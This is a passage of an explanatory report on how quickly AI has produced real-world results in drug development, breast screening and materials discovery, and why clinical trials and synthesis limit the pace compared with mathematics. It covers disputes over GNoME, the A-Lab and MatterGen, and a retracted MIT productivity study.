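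Recursion, an American company that merged with Exscientia in 2024, uses AI to compare huge numbers of cell images and look for compounds that make diseased cells resemble healthy ones. This led it to REC-994, a possible treatment for a condition in which blood vessels in the brain form leaky clusters. In a Phase 2 trial, some patients' lesions seemed to shrink after a year, but the trend did not last with longer follow-up, and Recursion ended the program in 2025. Its results have been better with REC-4881, which produced positive early results in people with an inherited disease that causes growths in the bowel.

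Schrödinger, whose software helped to produce zasocitinib, halted development of its own cancer drug, SGR-2921, in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment, IntuitionLabs reports.

Most conventional drug candidates also fail, so these failures don't show that AI drugs are unusually bad. They do show that drugs found with the companies' methods still fail for the usual reasons, including weak biology, toxicity and competition. The chemist Derek Lowe, cited by IntuitionLabs, argues that AI still does little to solve the hardest problems, which are choosing the right target and predicting what will be toxic in people.

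Isomorphic Labs, a sister company of Google DeepMind, has better-known technology than any of these but has moved more slowly toward patients. Its technology builds on AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. Demis Hassabis, who runs both companies, said in January 2025 that he hoped to have AI-designed drugs in trials by the end of that year. A year later he was aiming for the end of 2026. Axios' *AI turns to health care for an image fix*, from August 2026, mentions a recent $2.1 billion funding round and research collaborations with Novartis, Eli Lilly and Johnson & Johnson, but no drug in trials.

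### Breast screening

AI's clearest benefit to patients so far comes from reading X-rays. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial, led by Kristina Lång of Lund University, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. In the AI group, software scored each examination from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read each examination that scored 9 or lower, and two read each one that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists.

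| | With AI | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With AI, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found 29 percent more cancers. The increase in detections could be misleading on its own, because some small tumors would never have harmed anyone. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next screening. The number of interval cancers would not fall if AI only helped find more harmless tumors, or if a radiologist reading alone missed dangerous ones.

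The final results, from January 2026, show 12 percent fewer interval cancers with AI. The uncertainty range is from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, so the trial didn't prove a reduction. It did meet its goal of showing that the new method is not meaningfully worse, which is enough to make the method attractive because it nearly halves the reading workload. Nobody yet knows whether it prevents deaths, and finding out would take a much longer follow-up.

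The breast-screening trial enrolled its first women in April 2021. It had good evidence on workload and safety by August 2023, and its interval-cancer results arrived less than five years after the start. If it keeps to schedule, the drug rentosertib will have taken just over eight years from first human dose to first Phase 3 results. The screening trial could move faster because screening programs already have the women, X-ray machines and radiologists, and participants don't have to take a new drug. The researchers could also count cancers within two years, whereas a drug trial has to wait for a slow disease to progress.

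Hospitals elsewhere may not get equally good results, because the trial took place in one region of Sweden with one manufacturer's software and fairly experienced radiologists. In the United States, one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to eliminate.

### AlphaFold, antibiotics and general-purpose models

AlphaFold's main effect so far has been on research. A protein's shape largely determines what it does, and working it out by experiment can take months or years. In 2022, DeepMind released predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins. According to an analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, a research group, which DeepMind publicized in November 2025, scientists who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 percent more new experimental protein structures. These tended to be less similar to known structures.

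AlphaFold's predictions led to more experiments partly because X-ray measurements of a protein crystal are hard to interpret without a rough idea of the protein's shape, which AlphaFold can supply. The size of the effect is less certain, because ambitious, well-funded laboratories probably adopted AlphaFold first and might have solved more structures even without it. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but seldom remove it. Still, other researchers have used AlphaFold on a very large scale, far more than they have used any of the AI theorems.

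AI-designed antibiotics are at a much earlier stage than the coverage suggests. In August 2025, James Collins and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported using AI to generate and screen more than 36 million possible compounds. They made a few of these compounds, and two worked in mice, one against drug-resistant gonorrhea and the other against MRSA, a bacterium that resists many common antibiotics. Neither had yet become a drug candidate or entered human trials. Rentosertib took 44 months to go from drug candidate to the end of Phase 2a. At that pace, an antibiotic that became a candidate at the start of 2027 would finish Phase 2a in the autumn of 2030.

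All of these systems are specialists. The models that prove theorems are more general, and a few of their biological ideas have held up in the laboratory:

- In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks described an experiment in which GPT-5 designed recipes for making a protein without living cells. Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested more than 36,000 of them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The best recipe cut the cost of the protein by about 40 percent.
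- In October 2025 Google and Yale University reported on a model they had built from Gemma, Google's open language model, by training it on data from individual cells. It predicted that a drug called silmitasertib would make tumor cells easier for the immune system to recognize, but only in the presence of a little interferon, a natural signaling protein. Tests on human cells showed an increase of about 50 percent from the combination.

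The first result could save laboratories money fairly soon. The second is a lead for a cancer treatment that still has to go through every stage of trials. Many ideas that work on cells in a dish fail in patients, so this lead is promising but unproven.

### Health as publicity

AI companies have at least as much reason to advertise their work in medicine as their theorems. Axios describes health care as a way for them to repair an image damaged by data centers, electricity bills and fears about jobs. The Wall Street Journal reported in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares, was trying to reassure investors by talking about a bigger push into health and biology. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that he hoped for incredible results in the coming years and "some early glimmers in the coming months". Lloyd Price, who advises on mergers of digital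 health companies, called the industry's move into health "a bit of a hearts-and-minds play". He also said he often hears people ask which breakthrough has led directly to a drug.

Large sums in headlines can also mislead. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion, with $115 million (about 4 percent) due upfront. Isomorphic's 2024 agreements with Lilly and Novartis were worth up to nearly $3 billion, with $82.5 million upfront. The companies receive the rest only if drugs pass later milestones, which most drugs fail to do.

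The evidence behind these announcements varies a great deal. Anyone with the right computer can rerun the check of the Riemann proof without trusting Anthropic, but rentosertib's Phase 2a trial can't be rerun that way, so outsiders have to trust that the hospitals measured and recorded patients' breathing correctly. Random assignment, blinding, peer review and the possibility of an inspection make that trust more reasonable. The drug's effect would still be uncertain even if the records were perfect, because the trial had only 71 patients.

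Claims about the speed of discovery have weaker support, because a company largely decides when a project began and ended. Insilico has dated its selection of rentosertib as a candidate to both December 2020 and February 2021. An earlier company post, *Preliminary Phase 2a Readout for a Novel Drug*, dates the start of Phase 2a to April 2023, while a later account gives June. These differences are small and probably innocent, but two months is a noticeable part of an 18-month record.

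MASAI is the best-supported result here because university researchers ran a very large randomized trial and reported the outcomes they had promised to report. It received far less attention than the Riemann hypothesis. Insilico issued one press release when it launched its Phase 3 trial in July and another when the first patient took a dose in September. Neither event is evidence that the drug works, and the first results that could show whether it does are due in December 2029.

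## How quickly AI has produced results in materials

The best-known AI announcements in materials research are three years old, so there has been some time to see what came of them. On 29 November 2023, Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals and classed about 380,000 of them as stable. In *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*, Merchant and Cubuk (2023) wrote that the stable ones "could power future technologies". On the same day, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California reported that their robotic laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 new compounds in 17 days.

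As of December 2026, no product made from a GNoME prediction appears to be on sale. The A-Lab's researchers have lowered their count of compounds to 36 and now say they didn't mean that these were new to science.

### How a computer decides that a crystal is stable

GNoME modifies known crystals, for instance by swapping one element for another. A neural network estimates the energy of each new crystal, and GNoME then evaluates the promising ones with density functional theory (DFT), a slower method that calculates energies approximately from quantum mechanics. The DFT results then become new training data for the network.

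As an example of the comparison with competing compounds, suppose elements A and B form one known compound, AB, whose energy is 1 electronvolt (eV) per atom lower than that of the pure elements. A computer generates a new candidate compound, A₃B. The same atoms could instead form AB with some A left over. Half of the atoms would then be in AB, giving the mixture an average energy of −0.5 eV per atom. If DFT gives −0.55 eV per atom for A₃B, the compound counts as stable. If DFT gives −0.45, the compound should tend to break up, although this may happen extremely slowly, as when diamond turns into graphite.

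Each new compound also becomes a competitor for the others:

| Candidate | Its energy (eV per atom) | Best mixture of known compounds | Best mixture once A₃B is on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₃B | −0.55 | −0.50 | – |
| A₂B | −0.68 | −0.67 | −0.70 |

A compound A₂B can be more stable than anything known before the search but less stable than a mixture of AB and the newly proposed A₃B. This is why DeepMind gave two numbers. The 2.2 million crystals were more stable than the compounds already in the Materials Project, a public database run from Berkeley, but only about 380,000 remained stable when also compared with each other.

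The calculation does not show how to make the crystal or what it would be useful for. It is also based on a temperature of absolute zero and a perfectly regular arrangement of atoms, while chemists usually make such compounds in a furnace, where atoms of similar elements tend to mix at random.

### Novel, credible and useful

Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), two chemists at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the GNoME lists a few months after the announcement. In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, they reported "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful.

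Some entries were implausible. TbSmF₃₀, for example, has so much fluorine that its crystal contains whole fluorine molecules, which no known fluoride does at ordinary pressure. A more common problem was artificial order. Many entries put rare earths that are chemically almost identical, such as terbium and samarium, in separate fixed positions. In a real crystal they would almost certainly share the same positions at random, making the supposedly new compound a variant of a known one.

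This problem shows in the list as a whole, because assigning similar atoms to separate positions makes a crystal less symmetric. The four most common symmetry types among GNoME's stable crystals all lack a center of symmetry, and together they account for about a third of the entries. Among measured crystals, only one of the 24 most common types lacks a center of symmetry, and it accounts for 1 percent.

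To test novelty, Cheetham and Seshadri picked ten entries at random and found that each had essentially the same structure as a known crystal. The sample was too small to rule out tens of thousands of new structures in the list. If a quarter of the entries had new structures, ten random picks would still all match known ones about 6 percent of the time. Cheetham and Seshadri expected the list to contain some new structures, but had not found a strikingly novel one.

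Cheetham and Seshadri's harshest criticism was about usefulness. The list has 18,138 compounds of promethium, actinium and protactinium, radioactive elements that are available only in minute quantities. A ton of uranium, for example, yields less than a milligram of actinium. Another 23,529 compounds contain technetium, neptunium or plutonium. Together they make up 11 percent of the list, and a simple filter would have removed them. Cheetham and Seshadri would not call any of the entries a material yet, because chemists usually reserve that word for a compound with a demonstrated use.

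They also objected to DeepMind's claim of a tenfold expansion in the stable materials known to humanity, because GNoME covers only inorganic crystals, and materials also include plastics, glasses and composites. Berkeley Lab's announcement lists recyclable plastics first among the possible benefits of materials innovation, but GNoME can't design them.

DeepMind stood by its claims and replied that other scientists had independently made hundreds of the predicted crystals. Aykol (2024), one of GNoME's developers, put the number at 736 in slides for an industry audience. That is good evidence that the method can find real compounds, and Cheetham and Seshadri agreed that its overall compositions were credible. But 736 is only 0.2 percent of the stable list, and chemists made those compounds for their own reasons, not as a random sample, so we can't use them to estimate what share of the rest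 could be made. *From prediction to realization*, a review of AI in inorganic materials, still contrasts millions of predicted structures with several hundred made.

### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab was supposed to help close this gap. According to Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, it works like this:

1. Software trained on more than 33,000 published recipes proposes ingredients and a temperature, by analogy with similar compounds.
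2. Robots mix the powders, heat them for four hours and grind up the product.
3. An X-ray machine measures the angles at which the powder scatters X-rays. Each crystal has its own pattern of peaks, and other software works out which crystals would explain the pattern.
4. If less than half of the product is the target, a further program uses the by-products to suggest a better recipe.

The last step can work well. For one calcium iron phosphate, the program found a route that avoided two very stable by-products and raised the yield by about 70 percent.

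In March 2024 chemists at Princeton University and University College London disputed nearly all of the results. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through the 43 compounds that the A-Lab had claimed, including two that needed human help. They concluded that none had been new when the paper came out. For 36 of the 43, the A-Lab had reported that the target made up most of the product. They found these problems in that group, often more than one for the same compound:

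| Problem | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The researchers used a different structure from the one predicted | 8 |
| Someone had already reported the compound | 3 |

Mg₃NiO₄ is an example of the first problem. In the predicted crystal, magnesium and nickel have separate positions, which would produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21 degrees. The A-Lab's sample had no such peak. Chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix in any proportion, and that the spacing between atoms shrinks steadily from 4.214 to 4.172 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) as nickel replaces magnesium. The sample's spacing was 4.203 ångströms, about a quarter of the way from the magnesium oxide value to the nickel oxide value, as expected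 for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel.

The mixture is more stable at high temperature. At 1,000 °C, random mixing in these proportions lowers the free energy by roughly 0.03 eV per atom. The A-Lab accepted targets that were up to 0.01 eV per atom less stable than their competitors at absolute zero, a smaller difference than the mixing effect, which its calculations left out.

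Five other compounds were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. Chemists had described disordered versions of all five in the 1980s.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, conceded soon after publication that a person could interpret the X-ray patterns better, but said the aim had been to show what a laboratory could do by itself. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues published a formal correction, *Author Correction*, on 19 January 2026, nearly 26 months after the paper. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science", and replaced "novel" with "inorganic" in the paper's title. They also reanalysed all the X-ray patterns by hand, confirming 36 compounds, calling four inconclusive and removing one that had been in the training data by mistake.

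The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, counting a disordered version of a target as a success. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues put in their table.) The A-Lab therefore failed as a demonstration of discovery, but it is a fairly impressive demonstration of automated chemistry. It made more than two of its targets a day with little human help, although only 30 percent of its 353 recipes worked.

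Of the 17 targets the A-Lab failed to make, 11 involved reactions that were too slow under its conditions, and three probably involved errors in the calculated energies. A target's calculated stability did not clearly predict whether the A-Lab could make it. All the targets were calculated to be stable or nearly stable, so this doesn't show that the calculation is worthless, but small differences in calculated stability seem to be no reason to try one compound before another.

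### MatterGen and the tantalum oxide

GNoME generates a long list of candidates, which people then have to search for useful ones. MatterGen, a Microsoft system, generates candidates to match a desired property. It refines a random arrangement of atoms step by step into a crystal, much as image generators turn noise into a picture. In *A generative model for inorganic materials design*, Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues (2025) used it to look for crystals that are extremely hard to compress. Limited to 180 DFT calculations of that property, they found 106 crystals that were new by their criteria, compared with 40 from searching a list of existing candidates.

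The researchers also had one of its designs made. They asked for crystals with four different bulk moduli, a measure of resistance to being squeezed from all sides, and generated 8,192 candidates for each. Filters reduced these 32,768 to 75, and experts chose four to make. One attempt succeeded, producing an oxide of tantalum and chromium that the researchers identified as a disordered form of TaCr₂O₆.

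The target bulk modulus for this compound was 200 gigapascals (GPa), somewhat above the value for steel, and DFT predicted 222. The team pressed a tiny tip into the sample to measure a related kind of stiffness, then calculated the bulk modulus from that. The highest of four measurements gave 169 GPa, and the average was 158. The paper reports a result within 20 percent of the target, which is true of the highest value, but the average is 21 percent too low. The researchers preferred the highest value because the powder sample probably contained gaps that made it seem softer.

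The compound's novelty is disputed. Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, points out that tantalum and chromium form a series of such oxides. Chemists had reported the one with equal parts of the two metals in 1971, and it was in the collection Microsoft used to check for novelty. Ordered versions of it were in MatterGen's training data. Juelsholt also cites a bulk modulus of 181 GPa for this older compound, higher than any value Microsoft measured for the new one.

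Juelsholt then reanalyzed Microsoft's X-ray data and got 43 percent tantalum among the metal atoms instead of the intended 33 percent. Microsoft's analysis had assumed that the atoms don't vibrate, which is physically impossible, and this assumption distorts the estimate of how much of each metal is present. The sample also seemed to contain about 10 percent chromium oxide as an impurity, not 2 percent.

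In Microsoft's defense, nobody had reported the exact composition MatterGen proposed, and the researchers had said openly that their sample was disordered. Microsoft Research's blog post *MatterGen* has a section on this problem, and the team had written a new matching program to address it. Juelsholt did not contact the team before publishing, and acknowledges that the new estimate of the composition may also be wrong. Juelsholt found no other known compounds among the predictions Microsoft had made public, apart from some iron-based oxides.

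At best, the compound is a new member of a series that chemists have known for more than 50 years. MatterGen also generated more than 2,000 crystals that weren't in its training data but that other people had already made. These are better evidence for the system because they show that it can propose compounds that exist, although they aren't discoveries.

Smaller projects have had clearer successes. Helix, a science magazine at Northwestern University, describes a team that removed rare and toxic elements from a list of AI predictions, chose six targets and ended up with one new crystal, made of calcium, ruthenium and oxygen. In 2025 another group found two new crystals in the same broad class.

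| Project | Targets tried | Made | New to science |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab, corrected | 57 | 36 | None, according to its critics |
| MatterGen | 4 | 1 | Disputed |
| Team described by Helix | 6 | 1 | 1 |

### Automated laboratories as a business

Investors have put large sums into laboratories like the A-Lab. Lila Sciences, of Cambridge, Massachusetts, raised more than $500 million in 2025 to build what it calls AI science factories. Periodic Labs, co-founded by Ekin Dogus Cubuk, who helped lead the GNoME project, started the same year with $300 million. One of its goals is a superconductor that works at higher temperatures than today's. Both companies want their own experiments partly because the scientific literature leaves out most failed attempts, and AI models need those to learn what doesn't work. Smit and Garcia (2026), in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery*, also see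 scarce data as an obstacle, along with the complexity of synthesis, and want AI combined with deep chemical knowledge.

Lila's best-known early result in materials is a catalyst for making hydrogen from water. The company told The New York Times in March 2025 that two scientists working with its AI had found the catalyst in four months, a search that might normally take years. The usual catalyst contains iridium, which is very rare, so a cheap replacement would be valuable. But commercial equipment of this kind should last about 80,000 hours, or nine years, and four months of work can't show that a catalyst will last that long.

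Automation has worked best on narrower tasks, where researchers already know roughly what they want and have to find the right conditions. StatNano's *AI-Powered Lab Discovers Brighter Lead-Free Nanomaterials in 12 Hours* describes PoLARIS, a system at North Carolina State University that adjusts ingredients, ratios and temperatures to make tiny light-emitting plates without lead. The researchers compare its 12 hours with the years people can take to find a handful of promising materials this way. The comparison favors the machine because the 12 hours exclude the time spent building the laboratory and choosing the problem.

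### The nearest things to a product

One of the fastest laboratory results came from battery research. In January 2024 Microsoft and the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory announced that they had started with more than 32 million candidates for a solid electrolyte for batteries, narrowed them to 18 and built small working batteries with one of them in less than nine months. The material replaces up to 70 percent of the lithium with sodium. The batteries were laboratory prototypes and still had to go through qualification.

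An AI-designed sorbent for capturing carbon dioxide has come closer to use. Orbital Materials, a company founded in 2022 by a former DeepMind researcher, opened its laboratory in early 2024. That December it announced that Amazon would test the material in a data center, starting in 2025. If that schedule held, the sorbent went from first laboratory work to a pilot in under two years. Its practical value now depends on how long it lasts in service and how much it costs to capture a ton of carbon dioxide.

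The clearest case of a product on sale is an older one, an aluminum alloy for 3D printing. Strong aluminum alloys used to crack when 3D-printed. Researchers at HRL Laboratories in California knew that tiny particles of the right substance would make the metal solidify in small, even grains. They used software from Citrine Informatics, which applies machine learning to materials, to narrow hundreds of thousands of possible particles to a handful, and chose one based on zirconium. They published the result in September 2017, registered the alloy in early 2019 and announced the first sale, to NASA, that October.

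Two years from publication to sale is very fast. The researchers were improving a familiar alloy, and customers could use the powder in printers they already owned. The software played a fairly modest part, searching a database for particles that met a requirement people had worked out. As with the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, the label "discovered by AI" would give the software too much credit.

### How long materials usually take

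The US government's *Materials Genome Initiative for Global Competitiveness* (2011) put the usual time from initial research to first use at about 10 to 20 years, and set out to halve it. One of its examples was the lithium-ion battery, which researchers conceived in the mid-1970s and which did not come into wide use until the late 1990s. Individual materials vary a great deal:

| Material | Discovery or first publication | First sale or mass production | Time |
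|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium cobalt oxide, for batteries | 1980 | 1991 | 11 years |
| Neodymium–iron–boron magnets | 1982 | 1985 | 3 years |
| HRL's printable aluminum alloy | 2017 | 2019 | 2 years |
| GNoME's stable crystals | 2023 | None known | 3 years so far |

The magnets took little time because manufacturers could adapt a process they already used for an earlier kind of magnet. The first three rows include only successes, as does the earlier list of applied theorems.

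At the usual pace, the first products from GNoME's list would appear between 2033 and 2043, so their absence in 2026 is not evidence that the predictions are useless. At that pace, however, nobody could confirm within a decade that the predictions would lead to the better technologies mentioned in the 2023 announcement.

### The withdrawn study

For about six months, one paper seemed to provide excellent evidence that AI was already making materials research more productive. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*, posted in November 2024 by a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described 1,018 scientists at a large American company that had introduced an AI tool to its research teams in random order, beginning in 2022. It claimed that teams with the tool discovered 44 percent more materials, filed 39 percent more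 patents and produced 17 percent more product prototypes. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the weakest third gained little.

Economists took notice because introducing a technology in random order is close to running a proper experiment. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper, and newspapers reported on it. In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials research asked Acemoglu and Autor how the technology worked and how the company had made such gains. They couldn't resolve the doubts this raised and took them to the university. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May 2025 that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal, by which time the student had left.

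In hindsight, the paper's dates should have raised suspicion. For its account to be true, a company must have given hundreds of scientists a highly effective tool for generating materials in 2022, a year before GNoME and the first version of MatterGen appeared. Materials also take so long to develop that a 17 percent rise in prototypes within about two years would have been remarkable. But few of the economists who read the paper knew much about materials, and nobody could check with the company because it was anonymous.

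No study of similar size and design appears to have replaced the withdrawn paper. The remaining evidence is about single steps: the A-Lab's two compounds a day, PoLARIS's 12 hours, and the nine months for a battery prototype. These figures, most of them reported by the people who built the systems, measure how quickly a laboratory gets a sample. It is unknown whether companies that use AI bring more or better materials to market. The withdrawal is not evidence that they don't, because the paper's unreliable data can't support either conclusion.

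### Counting predictions and checking proofs

DeepMind had the same incentive to publicize 2.2 million crystals as OpenAI had to publicize 722 papers, and in both cases the larger number made the headlines. But outsiders could check the mathematics much faster. An independent program checked the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis in under half an hour. The A-Lab needed 17 days to try 57 compounds, and at that rate it would need about 310 years to try all 380,000 on GNoME's stable list. A hundred such laboratories could do it in about three years if every compound were as easy to handle as the A-Lab's targets, which were chosen to exclude toxic, rare and radioactive elements and anything that reacts with air.

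Even then, someone would have to decide what the robots had made. A proof checker gives the same result every time, but Microsoft's researchers and Juelsholt got different compositions from the same X-ray measurement. The argument over the A-Lab's use of the word "new" resembles the statement check in mathematics. That check took a day for the Riemann hypothesis, while the A-Lab's researchers took more than two years to clarify the word.

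Outsiders can at least reanalyze a measurement if they have the data. Microsoft posted its X-ray data online, which let Juelsholt find the error about vibrating atoms. Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the A-Lab's measurements from published images of the graphs.

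## Why proofs arrive faster than medicines and materials, and whether the skill carries over

Slow and uncertain checks are one reason AI has achieved less in materials and medicine than in mathematics. The fields also differ in how much data a model can learn from, how many steps must wait for earlier ones, and whose permission researchers need.

| | Mathematics | Materials | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
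| Time and cost of one check | Usually minutes to hours of computing | Hours to days for a sample, months or years for durability | Days to weeks in cells, years and up to $1 billion for a large trial |
| Certainty of the verdict | Almost complete, once people have checked the statement | Often good, but measurements can be ambiguous | A matter of statistics |
| Available data | Unlimited practice problems that a computer can grade | Plenty of calculations, few records of failed syntheses | Slow to collect, noisy and often private |
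| Steps in sequence | Many, but all at computer speed | Synthesis, characterization, scale-up, qualification | Cells, animals, then three phases of trials |
| Outside permission | None | None for a sample, certification for some uses | Ethics committees and regulators |

### Why cheap checks matter so much

AI models get better at proving theorems partly by trial and error. A model attempts a problem many times, Lean rejects the attempts that don't work, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the kinds of steps that worked. According to the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, mathematics attracts developers of general-purpose AI because this feedback is effectively unlimited and needs no human oversight.

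Suppose a model needs 100,000 graded attempts to learn something. If checking a proof takes a second, 100 computers can grade them all in about 17 minutes. The A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days, so it would need about 13 years to try 100,000. US regulators approve roughly 50 new drugs a year, and about one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds, so companies get final results on perhaps 500 candidates a year and would need two centuries to reach 100,000.

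The reliability of a check matters as much as its speed. Lean almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a model that searches for longer finds more right ones. Suppose, by contrast, that one compound in 1,000 would help patients, and that a test on cells passes 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. Out of a million compounds, the test passes 900 useful ones and 99,900 useless ones. Searching through more compounds adds to both groups, and separating them takes further tests, eventually on people. Real tests are also misleading. According to Du, in *The Scientist and the Simulator*, over 90 percent of drugs that work in mice fail in human trials.

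OpenAI's whole October run probably cost at most $4 million in computing, at the prices Leech and colleagues estimated. A large trial of an osteoporosis drug costs $500 million to $1 billion, according to Ruxandra Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. Even at the low end, a trial costs more than 100 times as much as the October run, and it answers one question about one drug.

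### Data, sequence and permission

Du distinguishes language models, which reason about text, from "simulators", which learn from data to predict how a physical system will behave. Simulators have done best where good data was plentiful. GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from decades of global observations. It forecasts ten days ahead in under a minute, more accurately than the physics-based system that had been the standard. In materials, researchers can automate the energy calculations that models like GNoME learn from. In biology, a single experiment can take months and cost millions of dollars, and Du thinks we arguably don't even know which data to collect.

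AlphaFold fits the same pattern. *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, calls protein structure one of biology's most tractable problems. DeepMind could train AlphaFold on the Protein Data Bank, a large, clean collection of protein structures that scientists had spent decades measuring, and there were already ways to check its predictions. No comparable data bank exists for cancer. A biopsy shows a few of a tumor's cells at one moment, and measuring what is in a cell kills it, so researchers can't watch the same cells evolve.

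AI can make fast progress on some physical problems as well as in mathematics. Weather is as physical as a tumor, but meteorologists have equations for it and a long record of past weather, and they can check every forecast within days.

When one step has to wait for another, adding more machines doesn't shorten the wait. OpenAI could run 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes at once and pass the best ideas between them. A drug company can also test many molecules in parallel, but it normally can't start Phase 3 until it has seen the Phase 2 results. Materials researchers are in between, since they can try many recipes a day but can't compress a nine-year durability test into a week. They can sometimes speed up aging with heat or voltage, but how reliable the result is depends on how closely the test imitates normal use.

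Getting permission to start trials is a smaller obstacle than people often suppose. In the United States, a company needs clearance from both an ethics board and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before Phase 1. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. Teslo's informal interviews suggest that Australian sites can start giving patients a drug about twice as fast. She would like the United States to copy Australia's system for most conventional drugs, but this wouldn't shorten the time patients then have to take them.

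### What a faster start would gain

A hypothetical drug might take 12 years to develop: five for discovery and preclinical work, six for trials and one for regulatory review. The seven years of trials and review limit the benefit of faster research.

| Change | Discovery and preclinical work | Trials | Review | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 6 years | 1 year | 12 years | – |
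| Discovery and preclinical work ten times faster | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 7.5 | 1.6-fold |
| Discovery and preclinical work instantaneous | 0 | 6 | 1 | 7 | 1.7-fold |
| Trials twice as fast | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 1.3-fold |
| First part ten times faster and trials in one year | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 4.8-fold |

Making preclinical work ten times faster would make the whole path only 1.6 times faster, and speeding it up further would hardly help. Even a tenfold speedup is optimistic, because preclinical work includes animal tests, which can't go faster than the animals' biology allows. In rentosertib's case, AI seems to have saved one to two and a half years.

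A higher success rate means fewer failed drugs for each approval, but it does not get the successful ones to patients any sooner. If 10 percent of drugs that enter trials win approval, a company needs to test ten on average for each one approved. At 20 percent, it needs to test five.

Improving drug candidates may still help more than finding them faster. Suppose hospitals and companies can start trials of only 100 new drugs a year, and about ten of those drugs are eventually approved. If AI speeds up discovery without improving the candidates, approvals stay at about ten a year and the extra candidates wait for trials. If AI doubles the success rate, approvals rise to about 20 a year with the same number of trials, and fewer patients volunteer to test drugs that don't work. So far, though, AI drugs haven't clearly done better than others in Phase 2, where most failures occur.

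### Why Amodei expects trials to shorten

The best-known optimistic forecast is from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who predicted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that powerful AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He used "powerful AI" to mean millions of copies of a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which would plan experiments and direct people and robots as well as analyze data.

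Amodei took several bottlenecks seriously, including the speed of cells and animals, missing data, the complexity of living things, and laws. He was very skeptical that anyone could get 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments have to follow others.

He mainly argues that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Many of them could have come sooner. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize that it could edit genes. He thinks hundreds more such discoveries could be made if someone saw the right connection, and that AI could find them at ten times the present rate. The recent mathematical results make this more plausible than it was in 2024, since several of the best proofs combined known ideas that experts hadn't thought to put together.

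Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so companies need huge studies to detect a benefit. The arithmetic supports him, since in many trials, testing a drug with twice the effect takes about a quarter as many patients. Rentosertib's Phase 3 trial will take 26 months to recruit 320 people. If a drug twice as effective needed only 80, recruitment at the same pace would take six and a half months. But each patient would still take the pill for a year, so the trial would shrink from 39 months to about 20. Regulators might also insist on more patients to catch rare side effects.

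He also pointed to the Covid-19 vaccines, which won approval in nine months. That speed depended on widespread infection as well as a strong effect. The Pfizer and BioNTech trial had about 43,000 participants, and its final analysis needed only 170 cases of the disease, which accumulated in under four months.

By June 2026 Amodei's forecast relied more openly on changes in the rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory pipeline. He wanted regulators to prepare to accept AI predictions in place of some animal tests, and records of earlier patients in place of some placebo groups. He also wanted more surrogate endpoints, meaning early signs (such as a change in a blood test) that reliably predict how patients will do later. Without reform, he wrote, AI would "simply jam or overload this system".

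### The case for a slower pace

Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replied that he was confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed, and used osteoporosis as her test case. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. In Phase 3, 83.7 percent of osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with 57.8 percent across all diseases. But the trials enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years, because researchers have to wait for enough fractures. Only two osteoporosis drug candidates remain in late-stage development.

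This is a strong example, but it doesn't fully answer Amodei, who was talking about much more effective drugs. By a standard formula, a trial needs about 250 fractures to detect a drug that prevents 30 percent of them, but only about 22 to detect one that prevents 70 percent. A very good osteoporosis drug could therefore have a much shorter trial, though people would still want to know whether it was safe to take for years.

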